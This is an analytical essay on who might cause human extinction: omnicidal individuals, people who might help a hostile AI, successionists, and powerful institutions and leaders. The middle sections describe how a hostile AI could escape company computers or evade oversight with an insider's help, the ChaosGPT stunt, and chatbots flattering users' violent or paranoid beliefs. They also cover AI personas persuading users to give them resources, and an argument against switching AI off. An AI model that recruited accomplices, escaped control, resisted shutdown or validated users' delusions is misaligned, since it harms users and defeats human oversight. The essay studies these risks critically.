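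Torres took up this problem in the first of the two 2018 papers, *Agential risks and information hazards*, and used the subtitle to ask whether the subject is "an unavoidable but dangerous topic". Torres had argued in 2016 that nobody can assess the danger without studying the agents. If that is right, the topic is unavoidable, and silence can also do harm, because police who have never heard of an ideology are unlikely to recognize it in a suspect's notebook.

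Most of this research contains little that would help an attacker, because it describes motives rather than methods. People who already want everyone dead don't need it to give them a reason, and many of its ideas have long been public. Ninian Smart published the world-exploder argument in 1958, and novels and films have featured doomsday viruses for decades.

The greater danger is probably imitation. Some school shooters have hoped to join a list of famous killers, and a scholarly catalogue of omnicidal people could become another such list. OpenAI now treats details about past mass attackers as risky. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will tell users less about these attackers, even if the information is available elsewhere, and will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm their attacks caused. Researchers could take similar care by leaving out flattering details and not ranking killers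 by ambition.

Matching motives to methods is riskier than describing motives. Torres discussed which weapons would suit which type of person, and Kallenborn and Ackerman explained how a saboteur might exploit an approaching asteroid. Few readers would have thought of that method, though it can't be used unless an asteroid is approaching. Kallenborn and Ackerman also suggested that governments classify critical details of future deflection missions, which seems a sensible limit on what to publish. Researchers can openly discuss who might want to end humanity and why, and share specific weaknesses only with the people who can fix them.

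## Which of them might side with an AI hostile to humanity?

A person who wants everyone dead has always needed a weapon that could kill everyone, but a hostile AI would do most of the work itself. A human accomplice might only have to copy a file or leave a machine running. "Hostile AI" here means any AI system whose goals, if achieved, would kill or permanently disempower humanity, even if it bears people no malice. Torres thought a superintelligence was more likely to destroy us because we were in its way than out of malice. One built only to make paperclips, for example, might use the atoms in human bodies as raw material.

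As far as anyone knows, no such AI exists yet. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of making humanity lose control. An AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. (Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, so AI may be getting closer to that point.) An accomplice could help with most of these. For example, an AI that couldn't escape from a company's computers by itself might do so with one employee's help.

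### What siding with an AI would take

A person knowingly cooperates with a hostile AI if they meet four conditions:

1. They accept the outcome they expect the AI to bring about.
2. They accept that the AI will still exist afterwards.
3. They believe whatever it has promised them.
4. They are willing to act, and don't merely approve.

An accomplice doesn't have to meet either of Torres's conditions for deliberate extinction, which are wanting everyone else dead and not valuing one's own survival. Someone could help the AI because they expect it to spare them, or to rule people instead of killing them. So there may be far more possible accomplices than people who would press a doomsday button. But some people who would press the button will be put off helping an AI, because it would still be there afterwards, doing something with the planet.

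A laboratory worker who thinks he is making a vaccine is not cooperating in this sense, because the AI or its allies have deceived him. Bribery is harder to classify. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories about the end of humanity, an AI that runs a social media service sends a robot with a bag of cash to an impressionable employee of another AI company. The employee takes the money, partly out of fear of the robot, and hands over a copy of a much more capable system. He knows he is stealing for a machine, but he has no idea that the theft will end in a world war, so he hasn't accepted that outcome.

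Using AI as a tool is different from siding with a hostile AI. In his interview with Stone, Gary Ackerman gave the example of terrorists who hack into an AI that controls nuclear weapons. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, several groups who want to kill everyone rehearse their attack with their AI systems in a simulated world until they have fixed every flaw. In both cases the people themselves want the killing, and the AI might be perfectly obedient.

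### Building one on purpose

A person could also create the hostile AI. Torres cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who in 2015 described many ways a superintelligence could turn out unfriendly, including by its programmers' deliberate design. Torres would count those programmers as agential risks too, although the AI would be the more direct cause of the catastrophe.

In 2023, Ackerman told Stone that terrorists might find it extremely difficult to create a malevolent AI and instruct it to destroy humanity. He called the idea "highly speculative" and thought the necessary technology could be five or fifty years away, or might never arrive. He found it more plausible that terrorists would remove the safeguards from an AI that someone else had built. This still seems more likely, since training a leading model takes a lot of money and computing power, while one insider might be able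 to disable a safeguard.

Someone who removed an AI's safeguards might be badly mistaken about what they were releasing. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a person who wants to rule the world and releases a superintelligence because he believes it shares his ideology. The outcome might be very different from the one he expected and was willing to accept.

The best-known attempt to give an AI this goal was probably a stunt. In April 2023 an anonymous user took Auto-GPT, a program that let OpenAI's language models plan and carry out tasks, named it ChaosGPT, and told it to destroy humanity and attain immortality, among other things. It looked up the most powerful nuclear bomb ever tested, failed to enlist another AI agent, and posted threats on Twitter, but got no further. The user had every reason to think ChaosGPT couldn't destroy humanity, so the episode is poor evidence that the user wanted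 anyone dead. It does suggest that if a capable AI would accept such an instruction, somebody would soon give it one.

### Believers and a talking statue

Apocalyptic believers could see an AI as the agent of a divine plan. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a 2015 attempt to found a religion called Way of the Future, devoted to the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Secular hopes for AI can also sound religious. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a techno-utopian dream in which the world is broken and the body is bound to die, but technology will rescue us from both. A group like Aum Shinrikyo, which already expected a corrupt world to perish, might not find it hard to believe that an AI would destroy it.

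Most believers expect to be saved, so they would probably help a hostile AI only if they thought it would spare them. Cult members already accept promises that nobody can check, and a persuasive AI could work out which promises they wanted to hear. Or a leader could claim to speak for the AI, and followers would then only need to trust the leader.

Apocalyptic believers could also turn against a hostile AI because of their scripture. The Book of Revelation, from which Aum's leader borrowed, describes a false prophet who makes a statue speak and has people killed for refusing to worship it. A Christian who expected the end times and met a powerful talking machine that offered salvation would have a reason to think it was the enemy. The Islamic State's prophecy also includes an Antichrist. In most of these stories, God or the saved rule the new world, so an AI that stayed in charge would have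 no obvious place in it.

No apocalyptic group seems to have tried to help an AI harm people, so any answer is a guess based on the groups' doctrines. Groups that worship an AI might be the most likely to help one, since they would have no trouble accepting its survival, though people don't usually worship a god they expect to kill them.

### Militants who hate the machine

The evidence about environmental militants is better, and it suggests that most would rather destroy an AI than help it. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes AI as a new focus for extremists who see technology as a "mega-machine" and people as its cogs. It calls Ted Kaczynski the forefather of this movement. It cites the researcher Mauro Lubrano, who found anti-technology currents among insurrectionary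 anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. These groups oppose technology for different reasons but agree that the whole system has to be brought down.

GNET distinguishes extremists whose final goal is to destroy technology from those who add anti-technology ideas to some other cause. The second group might be more willing to use an AI. An eco-fascist who wanted power for his own people could decide to use one despite objecting to it, much as anti-technology extremists already use social media.

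A study that GNET cites found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association doesn't show that the fear causes the support, and supporting violence in a survey is very different from committing it. If fear of technology leads to attacks, the obvious targets are AI companies and their staff.

Militants who care about wildlife would also have to consider what the AI would do with the Earth. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, machines cover farmland with solar panels and ignore pollution that is toxic to people. In another, the AIs harvest "the organic biosphere, including humans" for building materials and fuel. These stories are not forecasts, but they show why removing people might not save other species, which would benefit only if whatever replaced us did less damage.

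A group with the Gaia Liberation Front's stated aims might side with an AI that promised to remove humanity and then shut itself down. But the group would have to trust a product of the industrial civilization it blames for ruining the planet.

### Lone actors and their chatbots

Lone actors would set the fewest conditions for siding with a hostile AI. A man who hates everyone has no doctrine about what should come after humanity, and he may not care whether a machine survives. If he expects to die, he may not need the AI to promise him anything. But someone like Eric Harris, who kept changing his mind about how many people to spare, would be an unreliable accomplice. Some attackers also want fame, and an AI's admiration would be a poor substitute for it.

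Several people have already acted on beliefs that a chatbot encouraged. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion he had created in the Replika app. It said it was impressed when he told it he was an assassin, and it called his purpose of killing the Queen "very wise". The motive was his own. He wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre of Indians at Amritsar.

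In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut after ChatGPT had repeatedly agreed with his paranoid suspicions, including that she had tried to poison him. The same year, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, that he had made a world-changing discovery in mathematics. He kept asking it whether he was deluded, and it told him he wasn't. Brooks harmed nobody and realized his mistake after consulting a different chatbot.

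In these cases the chatbots went along with what users already believed or hoped, with no sign of pursuing a plan of their own. We also can't tell how Chail or Soelberg would have behaved without a chatbot. But the cases show that some people will trust an AI on matters of life and death, which is most of what the third condition requires. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why people come to welcome being replaced by AI, reports that some ChatGPT personas have persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though it gives no figures.

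A hostile AI might partly overcome the unreliability of lone actors. A resentful teenager usually has to sustain his anger alone, and it may fade before he can do much with it. An AI could help sustain it by talking to him every night for a year. It could also approach thousands of people and need only one to follow through, or ask each for something so small that it wouldn't matter if most gave up. This is speculation, but it is a reason to take lone actors seriously even though any particular one would probably be unreliable.

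### An AI that creates new suffering

Critch and Tsimerman list a wish to end human unhappiness among the reasons people might want everyone dead. A strong negative utilitarian might therefore have a reason to side with an AI that would kill everyone quickly, but would also have to count any suffering the AI went on to cause. An AI that controlled the whole planet could cause a great deal, for example by running simulations full of creatures that feel pain or by building conscious machines to work for it. Torres describes a superintelligence that is told to make people happy and attaches electrodes to their faces to force them to smile, even if they are miserable.

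Suppose humanity's future would contain 100 units of suffering. If the AI kills everyone painlessly, there is a chance *r* that it will go on to create 10,000 units, and otherwise it creates none. Helping it changes the expected amount of suffering by

10,000*r* − 100.

This is above zero whenever *r* is more than 1 percent. A negative utilitarian who accepted these figures and thought there was a 2 percent chance of the AI creating all that suffering would have to oppose the AI, even if they would have pressed a doomsday button.

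But if people are going to settle other planets and create just as much suffering themselves (10,000 units), helping the AI would be better unless *r* were 100 percent. So negative utilitarians should fear a hostile AI only if they expect the future it would create to be worse than ours, and nobody knows how to estimate that. Still, the uncertainty should worry them, because an AI that would promise anything to get their help would promise not to cause suffering.

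Efilists want all sentient life to end, which would give them a reason not to side with a hostile AI if it were itself sentient. Guy Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, complained that nobody had asked for his consent before creating him, and the same objection would apply to creating a sentient AI.

### People who want AI to replace humanity

Successionists, a fifth group that fits none of the four types, think that AI should, or at least may, take humanity's place. John Leslie already reported this opinion among AI researchers in 1996. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children" and said he was less alarmed than many because he considered them our progeny.

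The most eminent successionist is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who received the Turing Award in 2025. He set out a four-step argument in *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organization represents all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
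4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. Even if all four steps of his argument are right, they show only that power will pass to something more intelligent, not that people will die or that the change will be good. Patel accepted the argument but objected that even human successors could be terrible. If we thought the next generation would be Nazis, he said, we would be very worried about handing them power.

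Sutton told Patel that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people" and called this a very important point. This fits awkwardly with the first step of his argument, that nobody can speak for humanity. If that is true, it is hard to see who could agree to succession on everyone's behalf, or what would happen to the people who said no.

Some of Sutton's other remarks are less reassuring. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" succession. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the writer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton began his answer, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." These remarks come close to accepting human extinction, but they don't express a wish for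 anyone to die.

Sutton also has a moral reason for leaving AI uncontrolled. According to *What is the future of AI alignment?*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of his talks, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. In another talk, summarized in *The future of AI*, he recommends decentralized cooperation over central control based on fear. This suggests that someone might help a hostile AI out of pity rather than hatred of people, for example by refusing to switch it off.

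### Worthy successors

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, promotes the idea of a "worthy successor". In a WIRED article that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted in part, he defines this as an AI so powerful and wise that people would happily let it, instead of humanity, decide "the future path of life itself". He compares consciousness to a flame that humanity now carries and that AI might carry much further. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites him in noting that some successionists explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying people.

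Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium that Faggella organized in New York in September 2025. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed that AI should work out how to merge with people and then control its own evolution, though only a select group of humans would survive the change. This is much like a cult's belief that only the faithful will survive. A researcher from a major AI company said he was okay "on the cosmic level" with humans not surviving at all, because AI had learned from human writing and our spirit would live on in it.

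A person can be content with an outcome without wanting it, or want it without helping to bring it about by force. Reports can blur these differences. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes people who are "pretty okay" with AI subjugating, replacing or wiping out humanity, which is bad enough but is not the same as hoping for it. A successionist might also imagine a gradual end in which people merge with machines or choose not to have children. Les Knight also wants voluntary extinction, but for the sake of nature.

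Critics doubt that AI succession could ever be voluntary. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* points out that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring it about would be force or trickery. *Why I am not a successionist* compares succession to a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may well be better than the chimpanzees, but they are not the chimpanzees' descendants. The comparison is a good answer to people who call AIs our children, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only the quality of the successor matters.

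### Would a successionist help a hostile AI?

Successionists are the only group whose whole aim is the AI's survival. Whether they would help a hostile AI depends on what they think makes a successor worthy. Faggella would presumably refuse to help an AI that turned the world into paperclips. The more permissive researcher at the symposium might not object to an AI that killed people if it went on to achieve something impressive.

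A hostile AI would have good reason to seem like a worthy successor to humanity, and a successionist who wanted to believe in it might be easy to fool. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that some people in the industry might want to believe because they are building AI despite knowing the arguments that it could be disastrous, and successionism lets them see themselves as heroes rather than villains. This is a plausible guess about their psychology, without data to support it, and it isn't evidence for or against successionism.

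Successionists may also be unusually well placed to help such an AI. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, according to Vox, which calls successionism "highly influential". But attendance is weak evidence of agreement, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. *Why I am not a successionist* gives its author's impression that a large fraction of people working on AI safety would accept replacement by a good enough AI, while *The Memetics of AI Successionism* considers such ideologies less common than other ways of justifying work on AI. Nobody seems to have done a survey that would settle how common these views are.

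No successionist is known to have attacked anyone for the cause. So far they have held events, written manifestos and built AI, all of which is legal. The worry is that an employee with access to a powerful AI system might decide that it deserves to be free.

### Joining the winning side

The largest number of accomplices might come from outside these groups. In the last of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, two AI systems announce that they have taken over the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few percent of people, but less than half, accept them as their new government because they would rather ally with a rising power than oppose it. Employees of the company that made the robots are among the first to join, since they know what the machines can do. The AIs' supporters win the war that follows and live pleasantly for a while, but the AIs kill them too after building an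 economy that no longer needs people.

These people knowingly accept permanent rule by machines, so they meet all four conditions. They would fail the doomsday-button test because they want to survive. The percentages are part of the story and not an estimate, but many people have collaborated with human conquerors for the same reason.

Of the four original types, a lone actor seems the most likely to agree to help a hostile AI, and an environmental militant seems the least likely. A successionist inside an AI company could probably do more for it than either. Nobody has observed any of these people making this choice, so "evidence" in the table refers to their stated beliefs or past behaviour.

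| Type | Accepts the expected outcome | Accepts that the AI survives | Believes its promises | Willing to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic believer | Usually only if the faithful are saved (evidence) | Doubtful, unless they worship it (inference) | Might take it for a god or for the Antichrist (inference) | A few groups have used violence, none for an AI (evidence) |
| Environmental militant | Only if other species benefit (evidence) | Mostly not, because they oppose the technology (evidence) | Very unlikely (inference) | More likely to attack AI than to help it (inference) |
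| Lone actor | Varies, even within one person's diary (evidence) | Probably indifferent (inference) | Some people have trusted chatbots this far (evidence) | Some would, but unreliably (inference) |
| Negative utilitarian | Only if it reduces total suffering (inference) | Only if it neither suffers nor causes suffering (inference) | Has strong reason to doubt them (inference) | No clear case of violence (evidence) |
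| Successionist | Often yes, if the successor is worthy (evidence) | Yes (evidence) | May be too ready to think it worthy (inference) | Builds and promotes AI, with no known violence (evidence) |

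## Are powerful institutions a greater danger than omnicidal individuals?

People who want to kill everyone mostly lack the means. The governments of the United States and Russia, which hold almost 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, could kill billions of people but do not want human extinction. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks that most catastrophic risk comes from a few states, militaries and companies like these, which he calls "Agents of Doom".

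Kemp set out the argument in a 2021 essay for BBC Future. CSER, the Cambridge research centre he is affiliated with, quoted his main claim that the danger comes from "secretive, unchecked, power", whether it is nuclear weapons, climate change or new technology. In an interview quoted in Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he names the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry.

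### How to endanger everyone without meaning to

Kemp's agents keep the benefits of a dangerous activity while everyone shares the risk. Suppose a project would make a company's executives enormously rich but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is about 800,000. But each executive's chance of dying is only 1 in 10,000, roughly an average American's chance of dying on the roads in a year, and plenty of people would accept that for a fortune. Competition makes the problem worse, because if a rival will run the same project anyway, a conscientious executive who refuses will lose the profit without making anyone much safer.

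Secrecy keeps the public from objecting. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, describes how fossil-fuel companies suppressed their own climate research, funded scientists to confuse the issue, and set up fake community groups. He adds that ExxonMobil and others spread the idea that "we are all to blame" to shift responsibility to consumers.

Kemp doubts that any single hazard would kill everyone, so his example of human extinction combines several. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO begins injecting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This raises international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. The nuclear winter stops the injections, and the Earth then warms by 4.5°C within decades. The hurried evacuation of a high-security laboratory has also released a modified smallpox virus. The survivors never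 rebuild, and the last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

Kemp calls this story speculative, and the exact sequence is very unlikely because so much has to go wrong. But nobody in it wants humanity to end, so searching for omnicidal people would not have prevented it. Kemp thinks a more equal and cooperative world could have survived the same conditions. That is plausible, though stopping a pandemic or cutting emissions also takes powerful institutions, so weakening them would not always make people safer.

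### How concentrated is the danger?

Nuclear weapons fit Kemp's description best. Only nine countries have them, and 28 companies maintain and produce the American ones. The US president has four key advisers on nuclear strikes but can order a strike without their consent. According to Kemp, the latest estimates suggest that a full-scale nuclear war could cause more than five billion casualties. Such a war would probably still leave survivors.

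Responsibility for climate change is more widely spread. Kemp notes that ten emitters account for over 75 percent of countries' cumulative emissions. He also cites Oxfam research that found the richest 1 percent of people produced 15 percent of emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the richest 10 percent produced 52 percent. But a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, too many to be the "small, powerful band" that Kemp blames. His case is stronger for the obstruction of climate policy, which a fairly small number of companies organized.

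As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Building such models takes huge amounts of computing power and electricity, which keeps most competitors out. But this lead is less secure than a nuclear arsenal. Chinese companies publish models that are only months behind, and anyone with enough hardware can run them.

### Will it stay concentrated?

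Institutions seem clearly more dangerous than omnicidal individuals today, because they already have the weapons. Torres worries that this could change as technology spreads. Suppose, for illustration, that institutions have a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing human extinction, and that 80 omnicidal people each have a one-in-a-million chance. Together the 80 add about 0.008 percent, so the institutions are about 12 times as dangerous. If new technology made each person 100 times as likely to succeed, their total would rise to 0.8 percent, eight times the figure for institutions. But the same technology would probably make institutions more dangerous too, so they might remain the greater danger, as powerful actors often do in Sandberg and Nelson's model.

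Omnicidal people are also much harder to deter. A president who wants to stay alive and in power has a strong reason not to start a nuclear war, and can negotiate with rivals over how many missiles to keep. Someone who wants everyone dead, including themselves, would welcome retaliation and has no use for a treaty. With an equally effective weapon, that person would be far more dangerous than a government. But deterrence can't prevent error, and a government that keeps its missiles ready to deter an enemy has less time to discover that an alarm was false.

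Kemp could reply that an easily accessible doomsday weapon would probably come originally from a company or military laboratory, so restraining those institutions would also protect people from lone attackers. He points out that not rushing to develop AI would reduce the danger from surveillance and disinformation as well as from superintelligence. He admits that people usually dismiss this option as impossible or not worth the lost benefits.

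In the 2023 chapter, Torres asks who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened, and proposes integrating Kemp's approach with the study of omnicidal agents, because surviving this century will require dealing with both. The two fit together quite easily. Kemp is mostly concerned with who builds dangerous tools, and Torres with who would use them. (Reckless governments and companies already counted as agential risks under Torres's broader 2016 definition.)

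The person most to blame may not be the easiest to stop. If a company sold a tool that let a man engineer a plague, most people would mainly blame the man, but a regulator could have found the company long before anyone found him.

### Cruel leaders

Institutions have people in charge of them, and it may matter a great deal what those people are like. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that leaders endanger humanity's long-term future if they are high in some or all of four traits:

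- psychopathy: callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt
- narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance
- Machiavellianism: manipulating people to get power or wealth
- sadism: pleasure in other people's pain

(Kemp also calls some corporations "psychopathic", but a company could behave that way even if everyone who worked there was kind, because of how it makes money.)

Althaus and Baumann's main historical evidence is Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on his friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had his men film the deaths of people who had plotted to kill him in 1944, and his minister Albert Speer recalled that he loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann worry that a similar leader might start a great-power war, ignore warnings about a dangerous AI system, or use AI and life-extending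 technology to rule forever.

It is hard to show that these traits caused the atrocities. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who caused disasters than in leaders who did well. Power may make people crueller. Lawless countries may favour ruthless candidates and also produce atrocities for other reasons. Althaus and Baumann discuss these problems and are "only somewhat confident" that malevolent leaders increase broad dangers such as war and totalitarianism.

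They reply that leaders with similar ideologies can behave very differently. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but did much less harm. This suggests that personality matters, although both men ruled later and had seen the results of Stalin's terror. A cruel leader is also not necessarily reckless. Stalin had atomic bombs for the last few years of his life and never used one in war.

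Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests of malevolence that a clever candidate can't fake, perhaps using reports from former colleagues or brain scans. They doubt that people can reliably judge malevolence on their own. Churchill, for example, thought Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, yet he trusted Stalin.

A test for malevolent leaders would work much better than one for omnicidal people, because malevolence is far more common. Suppose 10 of 200 national leaders are malevolent, and a test catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. It would flag about 19 leaders, almost half of them correctly. But a dictator could refuse to take it, and a government could use it to brand its opponents as psychopaths. Althaus and Baumann also consider selecting embryos against these traits, but think it would be premature to campaign for this. One danger is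 that a regime could try to breed out rebelliousness.

The career advice organization 80,000 Hours lists the problem as only "sometimes recommended" in its profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, because it knows of fewer high-impact ways to work on this problem than on its top priorities.

### Fanatical beliefs

Althaus and Baumann concede that extremist ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than individual personalities have. They focused on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against such ideologies or for political stability. The later essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* focuses on belief, and describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means necessary. Many fanatics are not especially cruel by temperament, and some willingly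 die for their cause, which a self-centred psychopath is unlikely to do.

According to the essay, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Fanatical actors were responsible for 69 percent of deaths from mass violence in that period, about 174 million people, and non-fanatical actors for 16 percent. Hitler, Lenin and Mao all held fanatical beliefs years before they took power, so their beliefs were not simply a result of being in power.

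The essay also explains that fanatics are hard to bargain with because they won't trade away anything they consider sacred, and because their enemies believe their threats more than their promises. They therefore share some of omnicidal people's resistance to deterrence, and they have repeatedly controlled armies. But most want their own side to survive, so pressure can still work. Imperial Japan's government treated surrender as an unthinkable disgrace, but surrendered after the second atomic bomb.

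These death tolls can't settle whether fanatics are more dangerous than Kemp's institutions, because they count only intentional killing, not accidental famines or pandemics. Kemp cites an estimate that particles from burning fossil fuels caused about 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. At that rate, pollution would kill as many people in 17 years as the essay attributes to fanatics in more than two centuries. Neither figure measures extinction risk, since air pollution won't end humanity and none of the atrocities did.

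The essay counts only intentional deaths, on the grounds that technology will eventually let people prevent most accidental harm, so the future will depend on what powerful people want. This may be true of a very advanced civilization, but humanity would first have to survive long enough to become one.

In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian sociologist raised a different objection, that confident, apparently rational worldviews can be dangerous too. The sociologist's example was the anti-communist purges in Indonesia in 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people. Western powers that presented liberal democracy as good for everyone encouraged the purges and provided intelligence support. A co-author of the essay replied that fanatical anti-communism had largely driven the killings, and that the democracies had failed to live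 up to their principles. Another commenter pointed out that Marxists often defend communism in the same way.

The author's reply makes the theory difficult to test. If we call any government fanatical once it has helped commit an atrocity, fanaticism will explain every atrocity. The author's better answer was that democracies have to hide such operations from their own legislatures and voters, and that a free press, courts and elections help correct these abuses. But this correction came too late for the victims in Indonesia, and nobody would be left to make it after an extinction.

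### What to do first

Each view leads to a different priority, and some priorities would be useful even if the view behind them turned out to be wrong.

| Main worry | First priority | Would it help with the other dangers? |
|---|---|---|
| Omnicidal individuals | Watch for warning signs and screen people with dangerous access | Very little, because a reckless company has no plan to kill everyone |
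| Technology that many people can use | Restrict dangerous materials, laboratories and AI | Partly, but governments and a few companies would keep control of it |
| Malevolent leaders | Test candidates and strengthen checks on leaders | Yes, because checks also restrain fanatical or careless leaders |
| Fanatical movements | Protect democracy and keep powerful AI away from fanatics | Partly, because a free press can expose companies but may not stop them |
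| Agents of Doom | Reduce their secrecy and political power, and leave some technologies undeveloped | Yes, because nobody can misuse a weapon that doesn't exist |

Measures against dangerous individuals often make institutions more powerful. For example, the essay on fanaticism recommends controlling access to computing power and protecting AI systems from theft. Both would make it harder for fanatics and lone attackers to get a powerful AI, but would also protect the position of the few companies that already have one. Kemp adds that Agents of Doom tend to benefit when governments use emergency powers in a crisis.

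Kemp finds hope in the concentration of responsibility because it gives reformers only a few targets. But these targets are rich and practised at resisting, as the fossil-fuel industry has shown for decades. The Irish Times' *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a review of his book on the collapse of societies, notes that he praises the Irish Citizens' Assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public debate political questions. Random selection would address part of Althaus and Baumann's concern, since people chosen by lot are no more likely to be malevolent than anyone else. But an Irish assembly that rejected a dangerous technology could not stop another country from building it.

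Some reforms are simpler and would not need international agreement. For example, requiring the US president to get another official's consent before launching nuclear weapons would make it harder to start a war, whether out of malice or by mistake.
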